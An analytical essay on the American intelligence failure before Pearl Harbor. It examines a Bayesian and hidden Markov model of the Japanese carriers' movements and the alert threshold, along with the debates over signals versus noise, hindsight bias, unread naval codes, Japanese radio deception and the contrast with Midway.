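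The same reports had a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 between Manila Bay and Oahu. The odds favoring Manila Bay over Oahu were 8.9 to 1 before the reports and 9 to 1 after. Oahu's probability rose by about half, but only because the probabilities of Thailand and the Kuriles fell, which raised those of both American targets. To make Oahu as probable as Manila Bay, the analyst would have needed evidence nine times more probable if Oahu was the target than if Manila Bay was.

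The probabilities for Oahu and Manila Bay add up to 95%. Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that the Joint Chiefs should have been more than 94% sure that the carriers would strike American forces. They think the analysts never made this update, because later estimates still listed Thailand, Malaya or the Dutch East Indies as the most likely targets.

On 1 December the Office of Naval Intelligence's *Fortnightly Summary of Current National Situations* (1941) reported strong indications of "an early Japanese advance against Thailand". Four days later an Army memorandum to the Chief of Staff, *Supplementary Brief Periodic Estimate of the Situation December 1, 1941-March 31, 1942* (1941), called the occupation of Thailand Japan's most probable line of action. The Army thought Japan was too stretched to attack any of its objectives on a large scale with any assurance of success. The memorandum's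 list of moves open to Japan ranged from Siberia and the Burma Road to Malaya, the Philippines, Hong Kong, Singapore and the Dutch East Indies, but did not include Hawaii.

But both offices were writing mainly about where Japan would advance, and the 94% is about where its carriers would strike. It is fairer to compare their estimates with the probabilities for Japan's next objective. Thailand, Singapore with Kra, and Borneo together have a 74% probability after the update, so an analyst who expected Japan to move into one of them agreed with the model. The estimates also included attacks on American forces. The "war warning" of 27 November listed the Philippines as a possible target, and the Army's memorandum included an attack on the Philippines and Hong Kong to prepare for a move on Singapore or the Indies.

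Some of the criticism is still justified. Given the two reports, Thailand falls from the most likely objective to the least likely of the four in the south, yet both offices still ranked it first in December. Neither office gave a probability for anything else on its list.

The size of the update also depends on whether the large carriers belonged to the task force. *Japanese Naval Task Force* (1941), a memorandum to the Army's Chief of Staff on 26 November, passed on Hypo's report and described the task force's "Combined Air Force" as "consisting of all large carrier forces". Hypo's summary two days earlier had mentioned only shore-based air units and the small Carrier Division Three. News of the task force was strong evidence about where the big carriers would go for a reader of the Army's version, but a likelihood ratio of 17 is too high for a reader of Hypo's, who would have learned little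 about them.

### Following a hidden force across the map

The reports changed the probabilities of Japan's intentions. To estimate when an attack could come, the model must also include the carriers' position, which the analyst could not see. Blum and Paté-Cornell handle this with a hidden Markov model. A Markov model describes something that moves in steps between a fixed set of states, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state. The model is hidden when the observer cannot see the state and has only signals that are more probable in some states than in others. Here the state is the sea area the carriers occupy, each step is half a day, and the signal is what the American radio stations pick up, or fail to pick up, in that time.

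Blum and Paté-Cornell divided the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance a ship travels in a day at 27 knots. Land blocks movement between some triangles. In their model, an attack is certain once the force comes within 300 nautical miles of its target.

A full table of movements would need about 776 separate judgements, so a rule sets the probabilities instead. The force prefers the neighbouring triangle with the shortest path to its target, and each extra triangle on the path divides a neighbour's weight by about 2.7. If three neighbours lie four, five and six triangles from the target, they get about 66%, 24% and 9% of the probability of movement. The analyst then sets the chance that the force stays where it is in each half-day, at 5% under immediate orders and 40% under delayed ones.

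The calculation alternates between predicting where the force has moved and updating that prediction on the signals heard. In a simplified case, a force leaving Sasebo is equally likely to enter the open Pacific or follow the coast of China. The analyst then hears nothing for half a day. Silence is four times as probable if the force is in the open Pacific, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is there from 50% to 80%. The calculation then predicts the force's next movement from each place, weighted 80–20, and updates again after another half-day of listening.

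The model repeats this for each of the twelve combinations of target and orders. When the analyst hears nothing, the probability rises for combinations that send the carriers through waters where silence is probable and falls for those that send them where they would be expected to transmit. A signal about the carriers' position therefore also changes the belief about their target.

The calculation starts from Cast's dispatch of 26 November, which placed the large carriers in the Sasebo–Kure area. Blum and Paté-Cornell assign a probability of 1 to the force being at Sasebo because they read Navy and Army intelligence as having treated the dispatch as certain. But the dispatch was already wrong, and elsewhere in the paper they advise analysts not to treat any signal as certain.

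From Sasebo, the carriers need at least four and a half days to come within range of Oahu. If Oahu is the target, the chance that they get there by 11 December is 57% if the orders are immediate and 3% if they are delayed. The analyst gives each of these two cases a probability of a little under 5%. On 27 November, the analyst would therefore have put the chance of an attack by 11 December at roughly 3% for Oahu and 71% for Manila Bay.

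These figures depend heavily on the starting belief about the target. When Blum and Paté-Cornell spread the starting probability evenly over all the combinations, the chance of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December fell from 71% to 16%, and the chance of an attack on Thailand rose from 1% to 6%.

### Ten days of silence

Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that in each half-day from the morning of 27 November, the analyst heard nothing from the carriers. But Cast several times took bearings on deceptive transmissions that used *Akagi*'s call sign, as Hanyok describes. The model therefore shows how strong the evidence from silence alone would have been.

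The value of silence as evidence depends on how probable silence is in each place. Blum and Paté-Cornell based these probabilities on what American officers believed in 1941. Martin and Bellinger had allowed for a raid without warning, and Martin wrote in August that an attacker would make every effort to avoid detection. Analysts also thought heavy radio traffic was normal in the Mandates. So Blum and Paté-Cornell set the probability of hearing nothing in a half-day at 0.8 if the carriers were in home waters or on the open Pacific, 0.2 if they were near the Mandates or China, and 0.5 if they were close to any possible target.

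Suppose the analyst thinks the carriers are equally likely to be in home waters, on the open Pacific or in the Mandates, and for now ignores movement and the chance that the American stations were not working. After one silent half-day, the probabilities are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.8 to 0.2, or 44%, 44% and 11%. After two silent half-days, they are about 48.5%, 48.5% and 3%. Each silent half-day multiplies the odds of home waters over the Mandates by 4, so two days of silence make the Mandates very unlikely.

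The likelihood ratio between home waters and the open Pacific is 0.8 divided by 0.8, or 1. If an analyst initially thought home waters were nine times more likely than the open Pacific, correct updating on ten days of silence would leave those odds unchanged.

The paper's abstract says that the silence "carried considerable information" and compares it to the "dog in the night" in one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories. In the story, Sherlock Holmes infers from a watchdog's failure to bark that the intruder was someone it knew, because it would have barked at a stranger. The carriers' silence was likewise evidence against their being in the Mandates, where analysts expected to hear them. It was not evidence against their being in home waters, where a ship was as likely to be inaudible as one in mid-ocean.

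The messages from Hawaii and the Philippines did not always make clear how their writers interpreted the silence. Blum and Paté-Cornell quote reports from the last ten days such as "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters", which could mean that the fleet was probably at home or only that the writer had no information either way. These meanings imply different likelihood ratios, and a reader in Washington could not tell which was intended.

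Silence would mean nothing if the American stations had stopped working. The model allows for this by giving Hypo a 70% chance of being reliable and Cast 90%, because the Navy trusted Cast more. The chance that both had failed is 3%, which would reduce the 4 to 1 ratio only slightly in a single half-day. The stations were working, as the new call signs in Hypo's *Communication Intelligence Summary, 2 December 1941* (1941) show.

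When the force can move, silence begins to distinguish between the targets. Manila Bay is close to Japan, and a force with immediate orders to attack it would soon be in waters where silence has a probability of 0.5 or 0.2. A force bound for Oahu spends most of the voyage on the open ocean, where the probability is 0.8. Each silent half-day therefore counts against an immediate attack on Manila Bay, but not against an immediate attack on Oahu or a force still in port with delayed orders. In the results, the probabilities of an immediate attack on Oahu and a delayed attack on Manila Bay both rise. ONI's conclusion on 1 December that the carriers were at home fits a delayed attack on Manila Bay.

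The shift towards Oahu was slow because Oahu started out as a much less likely target than Manila Bay. Even if silence had ruled out an immediate attack on Manila Bay and changed nothing else, the odds against Oahu would have fallen only from 9 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. Blum and Paté-Cornell found that the gap in probability between the two targets narrowed as the silence went on, and that Oahu might eventually have become the more likely target, but only after far more than ten days.

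They also considered what a better signal would have done. If Cast had picked up a transmission on 1 December that seemed more likely to come from the northern Pacific, the probabilities for Oahu and the Kuriles would have risen. Further silence would then have returned them to their earlier levels. Only a run of such signals, or a single highly diagnostic one, could have outweighed the prior.

On 5 December, the estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within four days was about 0.5%. On 6 December, the estimated chance of an attack within seven days was 2.5%. So on the eve of the attack, an analyst who shared these assumptions and updated correctly would have thought Oahu was very probably safe for another week.

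### An alert on a small probability

Nevertheless, the model calls for an alert at Oahu on 2 December, when the probability of an attack was too small to be visible on Blum and Paté-Cornell's graph. This is because they set the cost of a successful surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert there at 0.00001, which makes the attack 100,000 times as costly as the alert.

The calculation includes the cost of an alert whether or not an attack follows, and assumes that a timely alert prevents the loss. With the cost of an alert set at 0.00001 and the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu at 1, an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack for which a later alert would be too late is greater than 1 in 100,000. The same method put the loss from a surprise attack on Manila Bay at a tenth of the loss on Oahu, so an unlikely attack on Oahu could matter more than a likely one in the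 Philippines.

Because the threshold is so low, the date of the alert depends mostly on geography. The model allows two days for the fleet to respond, and it discounts losses by 1.5% a day because American planners wanted to postpone war for as long as possible. Marshall and Stark told the President on 27 November that a delay until March 1942 would help, and 21,000 troops were due to leave for the Philippines on 8 December. At this rate, the loss from a war that began when they arrived, around 28 December, would be about 0.63 of the loss from one that began on 27 November. Waiting is therefore slightly better than warning at once, until the carriers could be close enough that further delay would leave the fleet too little time to respond.

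Blum and Paté-Cornell's first calculation, for 27 November, already gave 2 December as the best date for an Oahu alert, and that date stayed the same as each silent half-day passed. The warning came from the assumed costs and the time needed to sail from Sasebo to Hawaii, not from the days of listening. The silence still mattered to the result, though, as they note that a lower probability of silence on the open ocean would have delayed the alert.

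A simple test is to hold their probabilities fixed and vary the cost of an alert. The table compares the threshold at each cost with the probabilities they report for the last two days, leaving out the discounting.

| Cost of an alert, if a surprise attack costs 1 | Probability needed for an alert | 5 December: 0.5% within four days | 6 December: 2.5% within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (the model's figure) | 0.001% | Alert | Alert |
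| 0.001 | 0.1% | Alert | Alert |
| 0.01 | 1% | Wait | Alert |
| 0.02 | 2% | Wait | Alert |
| 0.05 | 5% | Wait | Wait |

A commander who thought a missed alert was a thousand times worse than a false one would still have acted on 5 December. One who thought it was twenty times worse would have waited on both days and been surprised, even though the probability was correct. The last column also overstates the case for an immediate alert. If the fleet needs only two days' notice, a commander facing a 2.5% chance over seven days has time to wait for more evidence.

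The prior matters much less than the costs in this model. If the analyst had initially thought an attack on Oahu a hundred times less likely, the probability on 6 December would have been about 0.025%, still 25 times the model's threshold. People who accepted Blum and Paté-Cornell's costs could have disagreed about how likely Japan was to attack Hawaii with little effect on the decision.

Those costs are the weakest part of the calculation. Blum and Paté-Cornell searched the papers of senior officials and found no comparison between the harm of an attack and the burden of an alert. They write that only their own "sense of history" justifies the figures, and they describe their cost for an attack on Oahu as extreme. Blum describes the parameters behind the alert as "entirely illustrative" in *Probabilistic models for warning of national security crises* (2012), the dissertation from which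 the paper grew.

Martin and Bellinger's view of what a successful raid might do to the fleet gives some support for assuming a very large loss. It is harder to accept that the loss from an alert would be only a hundred-thousandth as large. Sending the fleet to sea interrupted its training, and Hawaii had too few aircraft to keep up a full search for long. A search started on 2 December would have had to last five days to be of any use on the 7th.

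The threshold is also low enough to keep a base on permanent alert in peacetime. Someone who expected an attack on Oahu once in 500 years would put the chance in any two days at about 1 in 91,000, which is above the threshold of 1 in 100,000. A permanent alert is a far greater burden than a single one, and it wears out the crews and aircraft it relies on. The model therefore needs to account for how long an alert would last and how often it would recur, but it counts the burden of each alert only once.

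Blum and Paté-Cornell suggest that even the small probability on 5 December, half of one percent, might have justified ordering the fleet to sea if Marshall and Stark thought the downsides minor enough. Copple (2024) reaches a similar position in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, using Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to argue that waiting for a clear warning can have dire consequences for planners.

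Commanders can make that judgement only if they are told the small probability. Kimmel could not have learned from the warning of 27 November whether Washington put the chance of an attack on Hawaii at one in ten or one in ten thousand, a difference that could have been decisive for a commander responsible for the fleet. Blum and Paté-Cornell's most useful recommendation is that a warning should also cover less likely outcomes, especially those that would do the most harm.

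### Assumptions that shaped the answer

The model does not allow for the carriers staying out of the fighting. All twelve of its combinations end in an attack on one of the six places, and Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that no alert in it "is ever truly false", only premature. Yet Layton's belief that the carriers were waiting in home waters is close to this missing possibility.

If the analyst gives this hypothesis a probability of one half and halves the others, Oahu falls from 9.5% to a little under 5%. The silence does not raise it again, because a force waiting in home waters has the same 0.8 probability of being silent in each half-day as a force crossing the open Pacific. Under Bayes' rule, the silence alone was no reason for Layton to give up his explanation.

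Blum and Paté-Cornell also give their analyst knowledge that the officers of 1941 may not have had. They write that ONI believed from 30 October that all the Japanese carriers belonged to a single force. Hanyok argues that American naval intelligence missed the significance of this reorganisation and still thought of the carriers as pairs attached to other fleets. An analyst with that view would have had to track several groups of carriers, and could have thought that some were going south while others stayed at home.

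However, Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their single-force model repeats a "failure of imagination" from 1941, because it follows only the carriers and assumes one attack at a time. Japan attacked the Philippines within hours of Hawaii, without using its large carriers.

The assumed speed is also too high, which makes the alert come earlier. According to Hanyok, the strike force left the Kuriles on 26 November and was nearly a thousand miles further east on the 30th, an average of about ten knots. The model uses 27 knots. An analyst who allowed for a slower crossing would have expected the carriers later and had less reason to raise the alarm on 2 December. That might have helped, since an alert closer to the 7th would have been easier to sustain.

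Blum and Paté-Cornell chose all the priors decades after the attack. They describe these priors as their best attempt to reflect what officials wrote at the time, and say the surviving record is incomplete. Bayes' rule provides no way to check a prior, so if an analyst starts out thinking Manila Bay is a much more likely target than Oahu, that belief will affect every later step.

Another obstacle is the amount of work, since reaching the alert took about 14,000 numerical assessments. Of these, 13,248 were probabilities of silence for each area, each combination of working stations and each of twelve half-days. Another 776 were about movement and 103 about Japan's intentions. Rules and software produced most of them, and many repeat from one half-day to the next. In 1941 a staff would have had to do all this by hand, but could have done the short calculation with the three places and the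 4 to 1 ratio on a sheet of paper.

The model also assumes one analyst who knows what one decision-maker values and can warn that person directly. Blum and Paté-Cornell broke this assumption by treating the Joint Chiefs as one person, although Stark and Marshall had separate commands. In most organisations several layers of staff screen a warning before it reaches the top. An analyst in Turner's office who had worked out a 2.5% chance of an attack on Oahu would still have had to persuade those staff that the figure was worth sending to Kimmel.

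## Did the available evidence point to Hawaii at all?

In Blum and Paté-Cornell's calculation, Oahu stayed an unlikely target to the end because the reports fed into the model were about as probable before an attack on Manila Bay as before one on Oahu. Whether the officers of 1941 had better evidence than those reports is an old dispute. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, argued that they did. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she called evidence that bears on a coming attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading material around it "noise". On her account, the Americans had plenty of signals but failed to pick them out "because of a plethora of irrelevant ones". Some of the noise pointed to a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union, and some to sabotage in Hawaii.

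David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in a 1991 HistoryNet article that the surprise came from Japanese secrecy and had little to do with noise. "There were no true signals," he wrote. Japan told neither its ambassadors nor its consuls about the plan, and it never sent the strike force a radio message that mentioned Pearl Harbor, so codebreakers had no mention of the target to find.

Kahn's standard for a signal is too strict. An analyst can learn a good deal about the target from a message that doesn't name it, if the message is more probable before an attack there than before an attack elsewhere. But Kahn's objection holds for most of the evidence Washington had. The failing talks, the orders to destroy codes and the new call signs were all much more probable if war was close, and about equally probable whether Japan meant to strike Manila, Singapore or Oahu first. Wohlstetter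 was right that the Americans had good signals of war, but they had far fewer signals of an attack on Hawaii.

### The messages about Pearl Harbor

The Japanese consulate in Honolulu reported regularly on the fleet, and the Americans could read its codes. Kahn counts 20 intercepted messages about ship movements in Hawaii between 1 August and 6 December, and 59 about the Philippines. Army and Navy translators were finishing 50 to 75 intercepts a day, so the Hawaiian messages were perhaps one in 400 of those they translated in those four months. That supports Wohlstetter's argument that the important signals were hard to pick out from the noise. But the count is weak evidence about the target, because a government preparing to invade Malaya would want to know where the American fleet was even if it had no intention of attacking it.

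Tokyo's request of 24 September, which divided Pearl Harbor into five areas, is harder to dismiss. A naval staff that only wanted to know whether the fleet had sailed would not need to know which ships were at the same wharf. Kahn attributes the suspicious reading of this message to hindsight and repeats the innocent explanations that officers gave at the time. His count of how often Tokyo received reports of ships doesn't settle the question. The useful figure would be how many other harbours Tokyo asked its consuls to divide up.

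Blum and Paté-Cornell's initial probability for Oahu is about 6%. If the request was twice as likely when Japan was planning to attack Oahu as when it was not, that probability would rise to 12%. If the request was five times as likely, the probability would rise to 25%. An analyst could defend either ratio, and Oahu would not be the most likely target under either.

Two later messages were stronger evidence. On 15 November Tokyo told the consulate that relations were most critical and that it should report on ships in harbour twice a week, at irregular intervals. The Navy solved this message on 3 December. On 2 December Tokyo asked whether the warships had nets against torpedoes, and on the 6th the consulate answered that it thought the battleships did not. Tokyo had little reason to ask about torpedo nets unless it was considering a torpedo attack on ships in harbour. According to Parker,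 the Army translated the answer on 8 December and the question on 30 December. Solving and translating a message in the better consular codes took a week on average, and the codebreakers never solved 10 to 15% of these messages. So Kahn is wrong that no true signal existed in a readable code, but the Army translated the clearest one only after the attack.

### Judging the signals after the event

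The Joint Committee found in 1946 that, with more imagination and a keener awareness of intelligence, "someone should have concluded" that Pearl Harbor was a likely target, as quoted in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. The committee's members already knew where the attack had happened, and psychologists have since measured how much such knowledge distorts judgment.

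Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. He gave students a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a conflict few of them knew anything about, and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group.

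| Outcome | Average probability from students not told the outcome | Average probability from students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students judged an outcome considerably more probable if they believed it had happened. The ending they had read also affected which facts in the account they judged relevant. In further experiments Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the reported ending still shifted their answers towards it. He and Ruth Beyth then found a similar effect in memory. Students had estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. When they later tried to recall their estimates, most remembered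 giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had taken place.

The shifts in the table are equivalent to an extra piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 to 2.6. With a bias of that size, someone who would have given Oahu a 10% chance in November 1941 would look back and call it about 20%. The bias may be larger for a national disaster than for an obscure colonial war, but an effect like the one Fischhoff measured would not turn a remote possibility into an obvious one. The bias matters more when someone weighs a single piece of evidence. A reader who knows about 7 December can easily see how well the request for berths fits an attack on Oahu, but has to make an effort to ask how often a thorough consular service sends such requests.

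### The naval messages nobody could read

The best evidence about Hawaii was in the Japanese navy's radio traffic. To encode a message in its main fleet code, which the Americans called JN-25, a clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook, which gave him a five-digit group. He then took a series of numbers from a second book and added them to the groups in order, digit by digit, without carrying. If the codebook gave 45872 and the second book gave 78394, he sent 13166. A third book held the instructions, and each message contained a key showing the page and line of the second book where the added numbers began.

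By late 1941 American codebreakers could remove the added numbers to get the original code groups, but they still had to work out the meanings one group at a time. They had partly recovered some 4,000 of the codebook's roughly 33,000 groups, mostly digits and stock phrases from routine reports, such as those on ship movements. Hanyok compares the task to reading a foreign language with a dictionary that defines a random tenth of its words. Kahn is more generous, estimating that the codebreakers could understand 10 to 15% of each message.

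About half of the 4,000 groups came from a Japanese mistake. When a new codebook took effect in December 1940, the navy went on using the old added numbers for two months. The Americans already knew those numbers and quickly identified 2,000 groups. They recovered only about 1,800 more by the end of November 1941. In December alone they recovered 2,380, as Hypo and others turned to the fleet code after the attack. The jump suggests that a shortage of people had slowed the work, although the codebreakers may also have had more traffic once the war began.

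Parker argues that this shortage was decisive. The Navy's codebreakers in Washington spent most of their effort on Japanese diplomatic messages, and Hypo had no capability against JN-25. Between early September and 4 December, the stations in Hawaii, Guam and the Philippines intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages in JN-25 and four other systems, but nobody was reading any of these systems as the messages came in. Navy translators translated a selection of the intercepts between September 1945 and May 1946. Parker found the translations decades later and printed 72 of them.

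| Date (1941) | What the message contained | What it implied |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | The carrier command hoped to finish 100 torpedo attachments by 5 November, working night and day, for torpedoes that ran near the surface | An attack in shallow water |
| 4 November | Arrangements for two carrier divisions to fire practice torpedoes at anchored capital ships | An attack on a fleet in harbour |
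| 5 November | Limits on fuel oil carried in drums: under 600 tons on *Akagi*, under 400 on each of two other carriers | A very long voyage |
| 9 November | Orders for carriers, cruisers and destroyers to practise refuelling at sea | A very long voyage |
| 18 November | A request to collect a staff officer from Hitokappu Bay in the Kuriles on about 23 or 24 November | A meeting point in the north |
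| 19 November | A communications test that excluded "the forces presently en route to the standby location" | A force already at sea |
| 27 November | A report to the strike force on two Soviet freighters in the northern Pacific | The route |
| 30 November | A weather report to the strike force for places coded AI and AF | Oahu and Midway, to a reader who knew the codes |
| 2 December | "Climb Niitakayama 1208" | War on 8 December, Tokyo time |

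An analyst who read the first four of these in mid-November would have had good reason to suspect Hawaii. The American fleet at Manila had no battleships or large carriers, and the British capital ships sent to Singapore did not arrive until 2 December. Japanese carriers bound for either place would have passed close to their own bases and would not have needed hundreds of tons of oil in drums. Kimmel doubted that a torpedo dropped from an aircraft could run in the shallow water of Pearl Harbor, but Parker, in the earlier article *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, thinks the messages would have changed Kimmel's mind.

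Kahn answered that this, too, is hindsight, and the objection has some force. Parker selected 72 messages out of more than 26,000 when he already knew what the strike force had done. A reader in 1941 would have seen them among thousands of others, many about the southern invasions. None of the 72 mentions Hawaii by name. Even the weather report used the letters AI for Oahu, and Parker dates that identification to about 1942. Reports sent by mail took two weeks or more to reach Washington, so the last messages could have helped only if someone in the Pacific had read them. Parker also couldn't establish which code each message had used, so solving JN-25 might not have revealed them all.

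The argument from the torpedo drills holds despite these objections, because American officers knew in November 1941 which ports held capital ships. But they did not have the evidence of the drills, though they could have had it with more codebreakers. Parker concedes that nothing in the naval intelligence available to officials indicated an attack on Pearl Harbor.

Some writers claim that President Roosevelt learned of the plan and kept it from the commanders in Hawaii. Jacobsen's *A Cryptologic Veteran's Analysis of Day of Deceit* describes this case in a review of a book that argues it. Historians reply that nobody was reading the fleet code and that the strike force sent no signals to track. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) also objects that such theories reduce the Japanese to "mere puppets".

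### The carriers that seemed to be at home

The Americans could not read the text of the messages, so they depended on call signs and bearings, and the Japanese set out to falsify both. Hanyok reconstructed the deception plan from captured documents, interviews with Japanese officers and the messages translated after the war. He traces it partly to an incident in July 1941, when a carrier sailing south broke radio silence near Formosa to send urgent messages. The British station in Hong Kong located it, and a Japanese radio team on another carrier overheard the British report. The Japanese navy concluded that its opponents could follow its ships without reading its codes.

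Radio silence would hide the strike force, but Japanese officers worried that a sudden change after weeks of busy training would tell the Americans that the carriers had left, so they prepared false traffic to replace the real signals. From 8 to 13 November, *Akagi*, the battleship *Hiei* and a destroyer division exchanged messages with Tokyo three times a day. The navy's direction-finding centre ran these drills, and Hanyok thinks it was studying the transmissions in order to imitate them. On 15 November the strike force received new call signs for drills, while stations ashore kept using the old ones. The carriers' regular radio operators, whose touch on the Morse key the Americans might recognise, went ashore to Kure, Sasebo and Yokosuka to send false traffic. Aircraft from another group moved to the airfields the carrier squadrons had left, so that the usual flying and radio chatter continued.

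The ships' crews put slips of paper between the contacts of the Morse keys or removed fuses from the transmitters. Tokyo broadcast orders and weather reports to the force, repeating them on several frequencies, and the ships did not acknowledge them. *Hiei* and *Kirishima*, which had the best receivers, passed the messages on by flag and lamp. A Japanese listening post on Kwajalein, in the Marshalls, checked American traffic for any sign of an alert.

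In the two weeks before the attack, Cast took bearings on Japanese carrier call signs. They placed the commander of the carrier fleet at Yokosuka on 22 November, the carrier *Zuikaku* at Kure on the 23rd, and *Akagi* and *Hiryu* near Kure on the 27th. All were actually in the Kuriles or on the open sea. Hanyok estimates that the Americans heard a dozen deceptive transmissions at most. He suggests that the small number may have helped the deception, since it was enough to support what the Americans already believed.

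Even without the deception, the bearings were ambiguous until the force sailed on 26 November. Along the shortest path over the globe, Kure lies about 27 degrees east of north from Cast and Hitokappu Bay about 31, so a reading of 28 or 30 degrees fitted the force's real anchorage nearly as well as a home port. By 30 November the force was nearly a thousand miles further east, at about 45 degrees from Cast, so the 27-degree bearing that Cast recorded that day could not have come from the real *Akagi*.

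After the war Rochefort and Layton both accepted that the strike force had kept radio silence, but insisted that Japan could not have misled the American units with false traffic. Rochefort said the analysts had deceived themselves by fitting thin evidence to their own assumptions. Some thirty years after his testimony, Layton claimed that Cast had misidentified *Akagi*'s call sign on 30 November. Hanyok answers that the identification was correct and that neither officer questioned an intercept or a bearing in his reports before the attack. Layton himself had described a radio deception in April 1942, when he wrote that the Japanese had moved the carriers' call signs to fishing boats in the Mandates, though he had the place wrong.

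Hanyok's argument is stronger, with one reservation. On 1 December Layton left four of the strike force's six carriers, including *Akagi*, off the list he typed for Kimmel, although Cast had reported a bearing on *Akagi* the day before. Layton would have listed the ship if he had fully trusted that bearing.

Hanyok and Parker also disagree with each other. Parker attributes American ignorance to the lack of codebreakers, "not radio silence or Japanese deception." The two explanations are compatible. False call signs would have done little to help Japan if the Americans had been able to read the fleet code. Because they couldn't, the silence and the false traffic largely determined what they could learn.

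### How planted evidence changes the calculation

In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, analysts could not tell from the carriers' radio silence whether the ships were in home waters or the open Pacific. The real analysts also had radio bearings, which seemed to strongly favour home waters. Some of what looks like a failure to consider the open ocean may therefore be the result of analysts reasoning correctly from false evidence.

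Deception matters when the analyst estimates how likely a signal would be if the carriers were at sea. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the carriers have left on a secret operation and a 90% chance that they are at home. Cast then reports *Akagi*'s call sign on a bearing towards Japan. Suppose such a report is 30% likely if the ship is at home and 0.3% likely if it is at sea, where only a mistake by Cast could produce it. The likelihood ratio in favour of home is 100, and the chance that the carriers are at sea drops to about 0.1%.

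Now suppose the analyst assumes a one-in-three chance that a fleet leaving on a secret operation would leave behind a decoy that sounds just like the real ships. The chance of getting this report if the carriers are at sea is then about 10%. The ratio falls to roughly 3, and the chance that the carriers are at sea is still nearly 4%.

The two calculations differ more with each further bearing. An analyst who ignores deception and treats the bearings as independent multiplies the ratio by 100 for each one, and after five considers a secret voyage practically impossible. An analyst who allows for a decoy learns almost nothing from the second to the fifth, because a decoy that produced one false bearing would also produce the others, so the ratio after five is still about 3.

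On Blum and Paté-Cornell's figures, the difference would have determined whether to warn the fleet. They put the chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days at 2.5% on 6 December. Dividing that by about 3 leaves a little under 1%, still hundreds of times their threshold for a warning. Taking five bearings at face value would have pushed the estimate far below the threshold.

One chance in three is an invented figure, and the officers of 1941 had never known the Japanese navy to attempt radio silence on this scale. But they knew it was careful with its signals. Hypo had noticed that Tokyo was repeating messages, and concluded that the Japanese were disguising how much traffic they sent. In fact, some of those repeats were orders and weather reports for the strike force. Since the analysts had already thought of one kind of false traffic, they could reasonably have given some probability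 to another.

### The comparison with Midway

Six months later the same intelligence officers predicted a Japanese attack almost exactly. By May 1942 Rochefort's unit could read part of the fleet code, and learned that Japan was preparing a large operation against a place the messages called AF. Rochefort thought AF was Midway, the American island base north-west of Hawaii, though some officers in Washington disagreed. At his unit's suggestion, Midway radioed in plain English that its fresh-water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. The unit had deliberately created diagnostic evidence, since such a message would have been very unlikely if AF were anywhere else.

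Layton told Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, that the Japanese carriers would probably attack on the morning of 4 June from the north-west, on a bearing of 325 degrees. He expected American aircraft to sight them about 175 miles from Midway at around 7 a.m. War on the Rocks' *The Battle of Midway* recounts that after the first sightings Nimitz told him he was "only five minutes, five degrees, and five miles out". Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025) dates the forecast to nine days before the Americans found the Japanese force. That left just enough time for emergency repairs to the carrier *Yorktown* and for Nimitz to place three carriers in ambush.

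Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, compared Pearl Harbor with Midway and blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor on poor information. The comparison is attractive because so much stayed the same, with Rochefort and Layton working at the same base against the same enemy. The most obvious change was that they could read some Japanese messages by May 1942. If bad reasoning had been the main problem in December, it is hard to see why the same men reasoned so well in May.

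Betts (1989), in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, objected that a battle in the middle of a war is a poor comparison for an attack that begins one. Before Midway, nobody had to be persuaded that Japan would attack the United States, so the analysts only had to work out where and when. A commander already at war could also send out his carriers without fear of provoking the enemy or alarming his own government. The officers had just lived through one surprise, which must have made them readier to believe in another. So the code alone cannot explain the better outcome in 1942.

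Dahl partly agrees with each side in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). After comparing failures with successes, he concludes that warning works when precise, tactical intelligence reaches leaders who are willing to listen and act, which he thinks matters more than imagination or better analysis. The article *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) also treats the leader's trust as a factor, and credits Rochefort with convincing Nimitz to trust his analysis.

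The Americans had no precise intelligence about an attack on Hawaii in December 1941, so Dahl's first condition was plainly not met. It is harder to judge whether the second was. Kimmel testified that conclusions drawn from traffic analysis were "open to serious doubts" unless readable messages supported them, but Parker points out that he followed the daily reports closely. He never received a forecast with a date, a bearing and a distance, so we can't tell from the record whether he would have acted on one.

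## Which errors of reasoning does the 1941 record show?

Japanese deception and the unread fleet code explain much of the surprise, but the American officers also misjudged some of the evidence they had. Whether a misjudgement was bad reasoning depends on what a careful person with the same evidence would have concluded. Most of the habits that misled these officers are useful in ordinary circumstances.

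### Expecting Japan to do what it had practised

Analysts often base their initial expectations on what the other side has done before. In 1941 the Americans had an unusually long record to use. Hanyok describes how they had eavesdropped on the Japanese navy's grand manoeuvres since 1927 and had heard it rehearse the same war each time. Part of the fleet attacked targets to the south while most of the carriers and battleships waited in home waters. When the American fleet crossed the Pacific to respond, the Japanese met it in one decisive battle, which by 1938 they expected to fight near the Marianas. The American war plan fitted this picture, since it called for a westward advance in stages.

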